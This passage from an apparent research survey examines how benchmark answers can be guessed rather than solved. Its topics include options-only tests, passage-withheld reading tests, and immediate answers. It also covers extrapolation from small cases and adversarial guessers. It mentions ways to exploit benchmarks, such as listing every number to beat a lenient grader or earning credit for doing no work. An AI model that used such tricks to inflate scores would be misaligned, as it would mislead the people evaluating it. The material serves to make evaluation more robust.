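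On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models solved 83% of items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts under this filter. Some of these may still be lucky guesses, because a model that picks the right option at random will usually guess the wrong question. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how many lucky guesses to expect on four benchmarks with four options per question.

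| Benchmark | Solved from the options | Shortcuts | Expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 55% | 6% | 8% |
| MMLU | 49% | 9% | 9% |
| OpenBookQA | 51% | 21% | 11% |
| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% | 5% |

On ARC, the three models solved 49% of items without a shortcut. If they guessed blindly and independently on the other 51%, at least two of them would pick the right option on 15.6% of those items, or 8% of all items. If they always made the same guess, they would all be right on 13% of all items.

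Luck could explain all the shortcuts on ARC and MMLU, but not those on OpenBookQA or HellaSwag. Even if the models always made the same guess, luck would account for only about 18% of items on OpenBookQA and 8% on HellaSwag. These two benchmarks probably have many options that reveal the answer.

The shortcut count may also be too low, because the prompt asks the model to infer the missing question only after choosing an answer. If a model picks an option for a superficial reason and then makes up a matching question, the item doesn't count as a shortcut. The share of TruthfulQA items with flawed options could therefore be well above 6%, though it is probably below 83%.

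### Isolating the question's contribution

Another approach is to measure how much the question changes the model's preferences. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, compare the probability of each option x with and without the question Q, while the other choice-related input C stays the same:

ΔP(x | C) = log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C).

They propose a score based on this shift and report that, unlike ordinary probability-based scores, it stays stable when they alter the options.

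They use the same comparison to define choice sensitivity. They take the two options the model rates most probable when given the question, and measure how far the first leads the second in log probability, with and without the question. A decision is choice-sensitive if the question adds less to the lead than the options alone provide. For example, if the lead is 3 with the question and 2 without it, the question adds only 1, so the decision is choice-sensitive. Between 20% and 40% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the prompt listed the options, compared with 50% to 60% when the model instead scored each answer as a continuation of the question.

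This method doesn't settle the dispute, because it can't distinguish a flawed option from a correctly inferred question. A model that infers the question already favours the right option, so showing it the question changes little. A choice-sensitive decision can also be well founded. In the example above, the question favours the same option as before and would have been enough on its own to decide between the two.

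This dispute matters little for measuring a guess rate. If GPT-5 can score 55.7% on ARC without the questions, then a score of 55.7% on ARC is no evidence that a model used them. The dispute matters more for repairing the options, since an item that a model solves by inferring the question may need no repair.

An options-only score also doesn't show how much shortcuts inflate ordinary scores. *BenchMarker* reports that ten models, when given the full questions, averaged 73% on items with shortcuts and 77% on the rest. If shortcuts raised scores a lot, the first figure should be higher. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the items without shortcuts include some whose questions the models could reconstruct, and these may be easier.

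### Reading tests without the passage

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 380 four-option questions from RACE, a collection of reading questions from English exams in China. The models saw the question and the options but not the passage. They answered directly, with extended reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

| Model | With the passage | Without the passage |
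|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.3% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.8% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.6% | 47.1% |

The 11 models in the study scored between 47.1% and 67.4% without the passage. If Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored highest, could answer a share s of the questions without the passage and guessed blindly among the four options on the rest, then s + (1 − s)/4 = 0.674, so s is about 57%. Some of these questions may depend only on general knowledge or common sense. But RACE has been public since 2017, so the model may also remember some of the answers, and the study doesn't separate these two explanations.

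Benchmark makers can use the same test to remove weak questions. For QuALITY, a benchmark with long passages, Eltahir and colleagues dropped every question that at least two of three models answered correctly without the passage. This removed 49.7% of 3,972 questions, compared with the 15.6% it would remove if the models guessed at random. Qwen3-8B, which wasn't one of the three, still scored 33% without the passage on the remaining questions, above the nominal chance rate of 25%.

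A filter like this can't guarantee protection against later models. MMMU-Pro, an image benchmark, removed questions that text-only models could answer and raised the number of options to ten. Nine newer models still scored between 21.6% and 33.0% without the images, two to three times the nominal chance rate of 10%.

### Pooling options across questions

Eltahir and colleagues propose a way to make the answers to existing questions harder to guess. They take several questions about the same passage, combine all the options into one list, and ask the model to match each question with a different option. With five questions of four options each, the list has 20 options.

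If the questions are separate, blind guessing gets all five right with probability (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. In the pooled version there are 20 choices for the first question, 19 for the second, and so on, which gives 1 in 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16, or about 1 in 1.9 million. The general formula for a list of M options is

P(all N correct) = (M − N)! / M!.

The chance of getting a single question right falls from 1/4 to 1/20.

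These are nominal rates, and a guesser that reads the questions can do much better. A question about a character's motive will have motives among its options, so a guesser can often tell which options belong to it. The study's figures imply that about three quarters of Gemini 3.6 Flash's wrong answers on pooled QuALITY came from the question's own options, although these are only 3 of the 19 wrong options in the list. A guesser that could always identify a question's own four options would again have a 1 in 4 chance of answering it correctly.

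Lowering the nominal guessing rate can have little effect on how well models answer without the passage. Pooling four RACE questions lowers the rate from 25% to 6.25%, but models' average accuracy without the passage fell only from 52% to about 48%. (The second figure is approximate because the study reports only that models lost an average of 37% of their pooled accuracy when the passage was removed.) Seeing all 16 options together may even help models, since they contain more hints about the story.

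### What elimination credit measures

Pooling is more informative about how models use wrong options when they do have the passage. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) had already raised the concern that a model can choose an option because the others look worse, without recognising it as correct. Eltahir and colleagues define elimination credit as a model's ordinary multiple-choice accuracy minus its pooled accuracy on the same questions. A model that recognises the correct answer should score equally well with either list, while one that relies on ruling out three weak alternatives should do worse when the list contains plausible answers to other questions.

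On QuALITY, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% with four options to 92.3% in the pooled version, an elimination credit of about 3 points. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%, a credit of about 24 points. Blind guessing explains at most 8 points of Qwen's drop, because a model that knew 60.5% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 70.4% with four options and about 63% in the pooled version. The other 16 points or so are consistent with a model that can often rule out some of the four options without recognising the answer.

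The longer list is probably not the cause. The researchers tested this by replacing all the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups of questions, which kept the list the same length but made the wrong options easy to reject. On QuALITY, every text model then did at least as well as it had on ordinary multiple choice.

Some errors that lower elimination credit have nothing to do with elimination. An option written for one question may also be a good answer to another, and a model that picks it gets no credit. Screening models flagged this possibility for 7.5% of the pooled QuALITY questions. In groups with no flagged questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash got every answer right 56.2% of the time, compared with 52.0% over all groups.

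### When there are no options to show

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue for dropping the options and having models write and explain their own answers. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* supports this change by comparing 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. It finds that reasoning models are especially good at exploiting the options.

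For free-response questions, a question-withheld test can measure only the answer prior, which is how often each answer occurs. With neither a question nor options, every item looks the same to the guesser, so its best strategy is to give the most common answer every time. This scores about 0.3% on the AIME, and finding that answer requires only counting past answers, not running a model.

A guesser that can't see the question can still use instructions about the answer's format when these differ between items. For example, some AIME problems include an instruction to add a fraction's numerator and denominator. These sums tend to be small, so a guesser that sees only this instruction can choose a number below 100 and be correct about 0.5% of the time. A guesser has to read the question to do much better than this on free-response items. A strict test would remove such instructions along with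 the question.

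## Guessing from a quick look at the question

A guesser that reads the question can use the numbers in it, the likely size of the answer and smaller versions of the same problem. A heuristic guesser applies a quick rule or a shortened procedure to these instead of working through the intended solution. The table lists five kinds of heuristic guesser, roughly in order of effort.

| Guesser | Typical cost per question | Answers that resist it |
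|---|---|---|
| Combine numbers from the statement | Under a millisecond | Results of several different operations |
| Answer at once, with no written reasoning | A few words of model output | Results of long chains of dependent steps |
| Estimate the size and pick a likely value | Seconds | Large whole numbers with no known structure |
| Solve small cases and extrapolate | Minutes to days of computing | Results whose small cases are slow to compute or misleading |
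| Match a decimal to a formula | Seconds to days of computing | Results with no short formula or no fast approximation |

### Combining numbers from the statement

If a question contains three numbers, there are 18 simple candidate answers: the numbers themselves and, for each pair, the sum, the difference, the product and two ratios. A guesser with only one attempt needs a rule fixed in advance to choose among them, such as "multiply the two largest numbers".

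*EasyMath* (Karki, Kamphuis and Frey, 2025), a benchmark for small language models, includes a question about the final price of a $40 shirt after a 20% discount and then a further 10% discount. The answer, $28.80, is not among the 18 candidates, so guessing from them fails. Another question is "What is 5 plus 3?" A guesser that always adds gets this right, but adding is also the intended solution, so very easy questions can't be used to distinguish guessing from solving.

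EasyMath's grader makes lucky hits more likely than usual. It extracts every mathematical expression from a reply and accepts the reply if any of them matches the reference answer. A model can therefore reach a wrong conclusion and still get credit for mentioning the right number along the way. Karki and colleagues model the chance of such an accidental hit. Let Q be the set of numbers in the statement, I the set of intermediate values in typical solutions, and A the correct answer. Then

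P(accidental hit) = P(A in Q) + P(A in I) × (1 − P(A in Q)).

For example, if the two probabilities are 5% and 4%, the formula gives 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.95 = 8.8%. Karki and colleagues get an average of 4.19% over the benchmark. They use this average to lower the score of Llama-3.2-1B from 74.92% to 73.87%, and advise treating the difference as a margin of error.

The inputs are heuristic estimates, not counts of accidental hits in real replies. A program flagged questions where the answer matched a number in the statement or a plausible intermediate value, and the researchers applied a prior probability to each category of question, such as about 5% for word problems. The formula also assumes that a failed reply mentions every number in Q and I, which few replies do. The benchmark's results suggest that 4.19% is too high for at least one model. Pythia-14m, the smallest model tested, scored 1.85%,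 but it would have scored over 4% if 4.19% of its failed attempts had contained the right answer by accident.

### Answering at once

A language model can also serve as a guesser if it has to answer before it writes any reasoning, but telling it to do so isn't enough. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer. On GSM8K (school math problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems), 43% of the replies still ran past 16 tokens (word pieces), and about two thirds of these long replies contained a reasoning step.

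The reliable way to get an immediate answer is to write the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after 16 tokens. Tools have to be off too, because a model can write its reasoning as comments in a program. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off, so published figures for immediate answers mostly come from other models.

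| Model | Questions | Immediate answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 29 open-weight models | GSM8K | 25.9% | 91.9% |
| Median of 29 open-weight models | MATH-500, numeric answers | 22.3% | 77.2% |
| Qwen4-Max | 100 of the same MATH-500 questions | 83.9% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 907 easy competition problems | 45.2% | 90.6% |

The last row comes from Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). Greenblatt collected the 907 problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests, because better-known ones were unusable. Opus 4.5 immediately got 80% to 90% of problems right on MATH and on past AIME and AMC papers, and its accuracy was unrelated to their difficulty. A model that was guessing or calculating should do worse on harder problems, so this suggests that Opus 4.5 had memorised the answers. Memorisation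 may also explain part of Qwen4-Max's 83.9%, since MATH-500 is a public subset of MATH.

Other immediate answers are probably neither remembered nor guessed. A model processes the question through many layers before it produces its first word, and it can calculate there without writing anything down. Greenblatt tested this with 3,000 randomly generated arithmetic expressions, such as

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

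where // means division rounded down. The value is 2,034. Opus 4.5 gave the right value immediately for 46% of the expressions. The model can't have memorised random expressions, and the possible values are far too varied for a guess to be right nearly half the time, so it must have calculated.

Meaningless extra text also helps. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem raised Opus 4.5's immediate accuracy on the competition problems from 45% to 51%. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. *Reading Between the Dots* provides more direct evidence of this from two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Copying a model's stored internal state at the filler positions from one example to a second made the model give the first example's answer.

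In one pass, a model's hidden computation can include only a limited number of steps that depend on one another, because information moves through a fixed number of layers. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to combine a list of rotations into one of 60 possible results. Models that wrote down each intermediate result were right every time. Without writing these results down, a four-layer model could follow about 30 rotations and an eight-layer model about 110. On much longer lists, their accuracy fell to the 1 in 60 expected from guessing.

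The same researchers prove that on some tasks no model can beat guessing in a single pass once the input is long enough. This suggests that questions with many dependent steps are harder to guess, though it doesn't give a guess rate for any particular benchmark question, since each has a fixed length. Their tests on competition problems are consistent with this. With their reasoning erased, four open-weight models still got 13% to 33% of MATH-500 right, while Qwen3-32B got none of the harder AIME problems right.

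The answer format also matters. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after every sentence of reasoning and forced an answer. On multiple-choice questions, the answer given before any reasoning never changed in 50% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. On numeric questions, the range was 8% to 31%. These figures measure agreement with the model's own later answers, not correctness, and answers are more likely to match by chance when there are only four options.

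An immediate-answer score includes answers that the model guessed, remembered or worked out, so a strong model's score can be far above its guess rate. Changing the numbers in a problem, as Yao and colleagues did, can help identify memorised answers.

### Estimating the size

A guesser can sometimes find the answer by estimating its rough size. One of Greenblatt's problems asks how many three-digit palindromes, numbers such as 242 that read the same backwards, are multiples of 11. There are 90 three-digit palindromes, and one whole number in 11 is a multiple of 11, so the answer should be near 90/11, or 8.2. The nearest whole number, 8, is correct. Opus 4.5 got this problem wrong when answering immediately.

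The estimate assumes that palindromes are divisible by 11 as often as other numbers are, which isn't always true. There are also 90 four-digit palindromes, so the same method again gives 8 multiples of 11, but all 90 are multiples of 11.

When the grader requires an exact match, the success of such a guesser has a simple upper bound. Suppose that s is the rough size and that p(a | s) is the probability that the answer is a, given that size. A guess of a is right with probability p(a | s), so

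P(hit | s) ≤ the largest value of p(a | s).

If a guesser knows only the answer's rough size and assigns accurate probabilities to the possible values, its chance of being right is at most the largest of those probabilities. If the answer is equally likely to be any whole number from 1,000 to 1,999, the maximum is 0.1%. If the guesser also knows that the answer is a multiple of 4, only 250 values remain and the maximum rises to 0.4%. If the answer is known to be a power of 2, it must be 1,024. A large answer is hard to guess only if the question reveals little about its structure.

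The bound doesn't hold for graders that allow a margin of error. If the grader accepts anything within 1% of the correct answer, a guess of 1,500 passes for every answer from 1,486 to 1,515, or 3% of the range.

Models sometimes guess in this way when they can't compute an answer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a row. The typical model lost count at about 50 items. Past the point where they lost count, models that were wrong by more than ten tended to give certain round numbers, whatever the true count. A round number is a better guess only when the true answers tend to be round. If the true count is equally likely to be anything from 251 to 350, always answering 300 is right 1% of the time, the same as always answering 287.

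With a computer, the guesser can narrow the range by random sampling. If half of the sampled points land inside a region of area A, the standard error of the estimated area after N points is A/√N. To identify a whole-number area, the guesser should get two standard errors below one half, which takes more than 16A² points. That is about a thousand points for an area of 8, but 16 trillion for an area of one million.

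### Extrapolating from small cases

The answer to many problems is a count at some large size n. A guesser can write a program that solves the problem by brute force for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, fit a rule to the results, and apply the rule to the n in the question. Two counting problems show how this can fail or succeed.

The first is the circle problem from earlier, where the number of regions doubles up to five points but is 31, not 32, for six. To see why, start with one region and draw the lines between the n points one at a time. Each line adds one region, plus one more for every earlier line it crosses. There is a line for each pair of points and at most one crossing for each set of four points, so the largest number of regions is

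1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For six points this is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

The early doubling comes from Pascal's triangle. The formula equals the sum of the first five entries in the row that begins 1, n − 1, and the whole row adds up to 2ⁿ⁻¹. Up to n = 5, the row has no more than five entries, so the formula gives 2ⁿ⁻¹. At n = 6, the row is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and the formula leaves out the final 1.

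The other problem is to count the ways to cover a strip 2 squares high and n squares long with dominoes. The counts begin 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, so each appears to be the sum of the previous two, as in the Fibonacci sequence. This pattern does continue, because either a vertical domino covers the last column, leaving a strip of length n − 1, or two horizontal dominoes cover the last two columns, leaving a strip of length n − 2.

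| | Regions of a circle | Domino tilings |
|---|---|---|
| First five values | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 |
| Obvious rule | Double the last value | Add the last two values |
| Sixth value by that rule | 32 | 13 |
| Sixth value by fitting a fourth-degree polynomial | 31 | 11 |
| True sixth value | 31 | 13 |
| True twentieth value | 5,036 | 10,946 |

A guesser can't tell from five values which kind of rule to use. The polynomial gives the right answer only for the circle, and the obvious rules work only for the dominoes. For the circle, doubling would give 524,288 regions at n = 20, about a hundred times too many. Someone who computes eight values could still guess the circle answer, because they would find that a fourth-degree polynomial fits all eight.

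Knowing the form of the rule in advance can turn extrapolation into a proof. If someone has shown that the number of regions is a polynomial of degree at most four, five values determine it completely. For the dominoes, pieces can stick out beyond a given column in only four ways, since each of the two squares in the next column is either covered or not. This guarantees a rule that uses at most the four previous values, so a sequence that matches the Fibonacci numbers for six terms matches them at every term.

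Asking about a larger n doesn't make a pattern harder to exploit, because a computer can apply a simple rule thousands of times in a fraction of a second. An answer is harder to guess if the small cases are slow to compute, if the problem has no natural smaller versions, or if the values a guesser has time to compute fit a wrong rule. A question writer can check whether an answer is guessable by computing those values, fitting the usual kinds of rule, and comparing the predictions with the true answer.

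In the last problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), small cases suggest the wrong answer. The problem asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving a diagonal uncovered takes 2(n − 1) tiles on an n × n grid, which is the minimum for n = 2 and n = 3. At n = 2025 this formula gives 4,048, which Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) calls the naive guess. The correct answer is 2,112, and Epoch AI concluded that no language model had found it at the time.

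A better choice of small cases would have revealed the correct answer. The formula 2(n − 1) fails at n = 4, where it gives six tiles but five are enough. Since 2025 is 45², a guesser might try only grids whose side is a square number. Grids of side 1, 4 and 9 need 0, 5 and 12 tiles, which are 2² − 4, 3² − 4 and 4² − 4. Continuing the pattern to side 45² gives 46² − 4 = 2,112. Finding the answer this way takes a modest amount of computing, but proving it is extremely hard.

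In their paper on MathArena, Balunovic and colleagues warn that final-answer benchmarks can mislead because models may succeed through pattern recognition or brute-force enumeration instead of mathematical reasoning. The warning applies to most of MathArena too, since only two of its seven competitions ask for proofs. Only extending a pattern counts as guessing, though, because checking every case is a way of solving the problem.

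### Matching a decimal to a formula

Some answers are exact expressions such as π²/6, which are hard to guess directly but easy to approximate. The guesser computes the answer numerically, say 1.644934, and searches a list of simple formulas for one that matches.

This is more reliable when more digits are known. Suppose the list has 10,000 formulas with values spread evenly between 0 and 10. About ten of them will fall within any interval of width 0.01, so two decimal places aren't enough to identify the right one. An interval of width 0.000001 contains only 0.001 of them on average, so a match to six places is unlikely to be a coincidence. Longer lists require more digits. With a billion formulas, six places would leave about 100 accidental matches.

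Asking for a whole number made from the exact answer, as the AIME does with m + n, offers little protection against guessing. In the 1983 problem about 25 knights, the probability is 11/46, so the answer is 11 + 46 = 57. Given a decimal within about 0.00024 of 11/46, the standard method of continued fractions produces a short list of candidates that includes 11/46. Getting that close by simulation takes roughly 13 million random draws, which a computer can do in seconds.

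A guess can match the true answer to many digits and still be wrong. The integral of sin(x)/x from zero to infinity is π/2. Multiplying the function by sin(x/3)/(x/3) leaves the integral at π/2, and so does adding the corresponding factors for 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. With the factor for 15, the integral falls below π/2 by about 0.00000000002. Someone who extended the pattern from the first seven integrals would get the eighth wrong, and so would someone who computed it to ten decimal places and matched the result to π/2.

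## Models built to guess

An adversarial guesser is a model prompted, tuned or trained to get as many correct answers as possible without solving the problems. A benchmark needs to be tested against one because ordinary training can also push models towards guessing. Reinforcement learning, for example, rewards a lucky guess as much as a derived answer. Simple rules such as "always answer 2" give only a lower bound on how guessable a benchmark is, and that bound can be far below the true value.

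Feng and colleagues give SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, as an example. Its makers chose answer options that were hard for a group of simple classifiers, some of which were given only part of each question. BERT, a much stronger model that was given each question in full, then solved the test easily. Some of that success may reflect real understanding, but choosing options this way can produce questions that are just hard enough to make the chosen classifiers fail.

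Feng and colleagues also built a dataset that shows why a guesser should see the whole question. They added a code word to each sentence of a pair. If the first sentence contains the word A, the answer is "implies" when the second contains B, "contradicts" when it contains F, and "neither" when it contains D. Neither word alone predicts the answer, so a guesser that sees one sentence gets only a third of the answers right, while one that sees both can use the code words to get them all right. Limiting an adversarial guesser's effort is therefore safer than limiting which parts of the question it sees.

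### What to fix in advance

| Setting | A reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Information | The whole question, the answer format, the grader's rules, and the answers to other questions |
| Effort | A hard cap on tokens and computing time, tested at several levels |
| Number of answers | One, then ten, with a separate score for each |
| Practice | Training or prompt-tuning on some items, scoring only on others |
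| Instruction | Give the most likely answer, don't solve the problem, never leave a blank |

The guesser should know the grader's rules, because those rules may be the benchmark's weakest point. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer Reflection checked office tasks before training its Beam model on them. White-box attackers saw each task and its marking criteria, while black-box attackers saw only what a solver would see. A white-box attacker could often beat the EasyMath grader by listing every whole number from 0 to 999, because the grader needs only one expression to match. Reflection also required tool-use tasks to fail any model that changes nothing, since otherwise a model would get full marks for doing no work.

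Ariel and colleagues found that models often reason even when told not to, so the token cap is necessary. Tool access needs a separate limit.

*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) filters out every training problem that small models answer correctly in any of eight tries without thinking first. If the tries are independent, a problem with a 5% guess rate has a 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34% chance of removal, so about two thirds of such problems survive. The filter also removes problems easy enough for a small model to solve immediately. *LongReasonArena* (2025) likewise uses models to remove problems that are too easy to solve through shortcuts or guessing.

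### Wording the prompt

Telling a model to guess can make its guesses less accurate. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on questions about images without showing it the images. An ordinary prompt told the model to answer from the image. A second prompt added that the image was missing and asked for a best guess with a reason. GPT-5.1 did better with the ordinary prompt in 23 of the MMMU-Pro benchmark's 30 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

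Asadi and colleagues think the ordinary prompt lets the model use hidden patterns in the benchmark, and that the model answers more cautiously when told the image is missing. But the second prompt also asked for a written reason, so the instruction to guess may not be the only cause of the difference.

In other results, no single wording always works best. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tried five prompts on 400 legal exam questions, showing models only the answer options. GPT-5.6 scored 52.4% with the original prompt, 47.9% when the prompt called the task guessing, and 46.3% with the shortest prompt. Balepur and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling a model it could use any strategy raised its score. A careful tester would therefore try several prompts on one part of the benchmark, keep the best, and use it to score the model on the rest.

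### Training on some items and scoring on others

A model can also learn to guess from a benchmark's own answers. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, do this with benchmarks that ask about images or videos:

1. Divide the questions at random into five groups.
2. Train Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, on the questions, options and answers in four of the groups.
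3. Score the trained model on the fifth group.
4. Repeat the process, holding out a different group each time.

Every question then has a score from a model that didn't train on it. Brown and colleagues compare that score with the same model's score before training, to separate what it could already answer from what it learned. The whole procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about rooms and objects in videos.

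| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two largest gains are on benchmarks whose questions are generated from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 that offer them, and a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 that offer it.

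Prompting alone would have missed some of the guessable answers. The untrained model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, but training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar.

These scores only approximate guess rates. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gives to the correct option, which is how often it would be right on average if it picked answers at random according to its probabilities. Always choosing the most probable option usually works better, and by that measure the gain on MMMU is 5.4 points instead of −0.7. For questions with numerical answers, the score includes partial credit for near misses.

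The MMMU result also shows why a trained guesser can't replace a prompted one. The small model learned little from training on MMMU's answers, yet GPT-4o, with no such training, got 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to general knowledge, which a larger model has more of.

Held-out scores can still be too high if related questions fall in different groups. Brown and colleagues built a second guesser, a random forest, which combines many decision trees and uses hand-made features such as an object's average size. When they kept all questions about the same scene in the same group, the random forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8, while the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. They also suggest shuffling the held-out answers and checking that the guesser's inputs stay the same. If the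 inputs change, they contain information about the answers.

Models under test can learn the same patterns as a trained guesser from other data, even if they never see the answers it learned from. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on the real benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the videos (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without them (from 25.9 to 44.7).

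Training a model to guess from the options alone also exposes weaknesses in multiple-choice tests. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on MMLU-Pro, where the nominal chance rate is 10%. It scored 23% when only prompted and 41% after training. They also tested GoldenSwag, whose makers had cleaned HellaSwag to make it harder to answer from the options. A trained guesser scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original HellaSwag.

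Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Another X-ray question set looks harder to guess. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only medical model scored 55.3% on it, compared with 52.0% for always answering "No" and 68.8% for the best model with images. But the text-only model was a general medical one, and one trained on similar questions might do better.

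### A filter that failed against stronger models

Many benchmark makers use a guesser to find weak questions and then delete them. Ovcharov tested whether this works, using 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal court candidates. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options, in eight random orders. Ovcharov rejected a question if the model picked the right option at least five times, which blind guessing would do 2.7% of the time. This removed about a third of the questions.

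On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the nominal chance rate of 25%. Most weaker models also scored close to chance, but some stronger ones did much better.

| Model | Score from options alone | Expected from position habit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
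| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |

The third column shows the score each model would get if it chose letters at its usual frequencies, regardless of the options' content. Llama chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions, so its frequent choice of A explains nearly all of its score.

Ovcharov confirmed the pattern on 400 questions by putting the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores content, its accuracy for each position equals how often it picks that position, so the four accuracies add up to 100%. They added up to 143% for Sonnet and 201% for GPT-5.6.

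The filter found real flaws. On a sample of rejected questions, 11 of 12 other models scored between 51.8% and 78.9%. But it mainly found flaws that Haiku could exploit. GPT-5.6 scored 78.9% on the rejected questions and 51.5% on the rest, which implies about 60% on the whole exam, so deleting a third of the questions lowered its score by only about nine points.

A simpler guesser in the study was stronger than its reported score suggests. Ovcharov searched Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option. In 19.6% of questions, the opening words of exactly one option appeared there, and that option was correct 65.1% of the time. The paper gives this guesser a score of 12.8% because it counts every other question as wrong. If the guesser had picked at random on those questions, it would have scored 12.8% + 80.4%/4 = 32.9%, not far below Haiku's 38.3% on the unfiltered exam. An adversarial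 guesser should therefore answer every question.

The same method found nothing to exploit in LEXam, a set of Swiss law questions. Sonnet and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8% from the options alone. Every option refers to numbered statements in the question, as in "i and iii", and means nothing without them.

Ovcharov's main result covers one exam and one filtering model, so it doesn't prove that every such filter will fail. The paper recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will remain.

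### Deleting a cue and deleting the items that carry it

Ovcharov contrasts this result with a study by Watson and colleagues of 33,158 British employment tribunal claims. Models had to predict each outcome, but the judgments contained language that revealed it. Watson and colleagues removed the revealing features from every case, and predictions were almost as accurate as before. Ovcharov concludes that deleting a cue from every item leaves the measurement intact, but deleting the items that carry the cue does not.

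The difference arises because a guesser has to find the items to delete, so any cue it misses stays in the benchmark, where a better model can use it. Deleting a cue protects against every model that would have used it, but someone has to identify the cue first.

Removing one cue can create another, as one of Ovcharov's experiments shows. To make all the options read like real law, Ovcharov replaced the wrong ones with correct answers to other questions. Sonnet's score from the options alone fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. Ovcharov considers the new questions as exploitable as the old ones, because a guesser could rule out whatever Sonnet picks. That seems too strong, since a guesser that did this and picked at random from the other three options would be right (1 − 0.168)/3 ≈ 28% of the time, and would need another clue to do much better.

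Deleting questions can also remove many good ones. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, a microscopy test with up to five options per question. If three models guessed blindly and independently among five options, the same rule would remove 1 − (4/5)³ ≈ 49% of even a flawless test. The remaining questions are also unrepresentative, since all three models had picked wrong options for them without the images. On these questions GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% with the images, less than the 20% expected from blind guessing among five options.

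Brown and colleagues check whether a filter removes the right questions by comparing it with deleting the same number at random. Their hand-written rules removed 54% of VSI-Bench. For the video model they had trained on similar questions, this widened the gap between scores with and without the videos from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random deletion left it at 12.4. The rules did target guessable questions, but they also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 85.7% of one type of question about directions and only 2.3% of an easier type.

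### Did anyone test the Leipzig rule?

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* required answers that a reader would have no realistic chance of guessing in several tries, but it reports no test with a guesser. Stump and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro check each question against the guidelines, which gives an opinion about guessability but doesn't measure how often the answers can be guessed.

They also accepted only questions that at most three of five models answered correctly. This screens out easy questions but hardly any guessable ones. If all five models were only guessing, each with a 10% chance of being right, four or more would be right on fewer than one question in 2,000.

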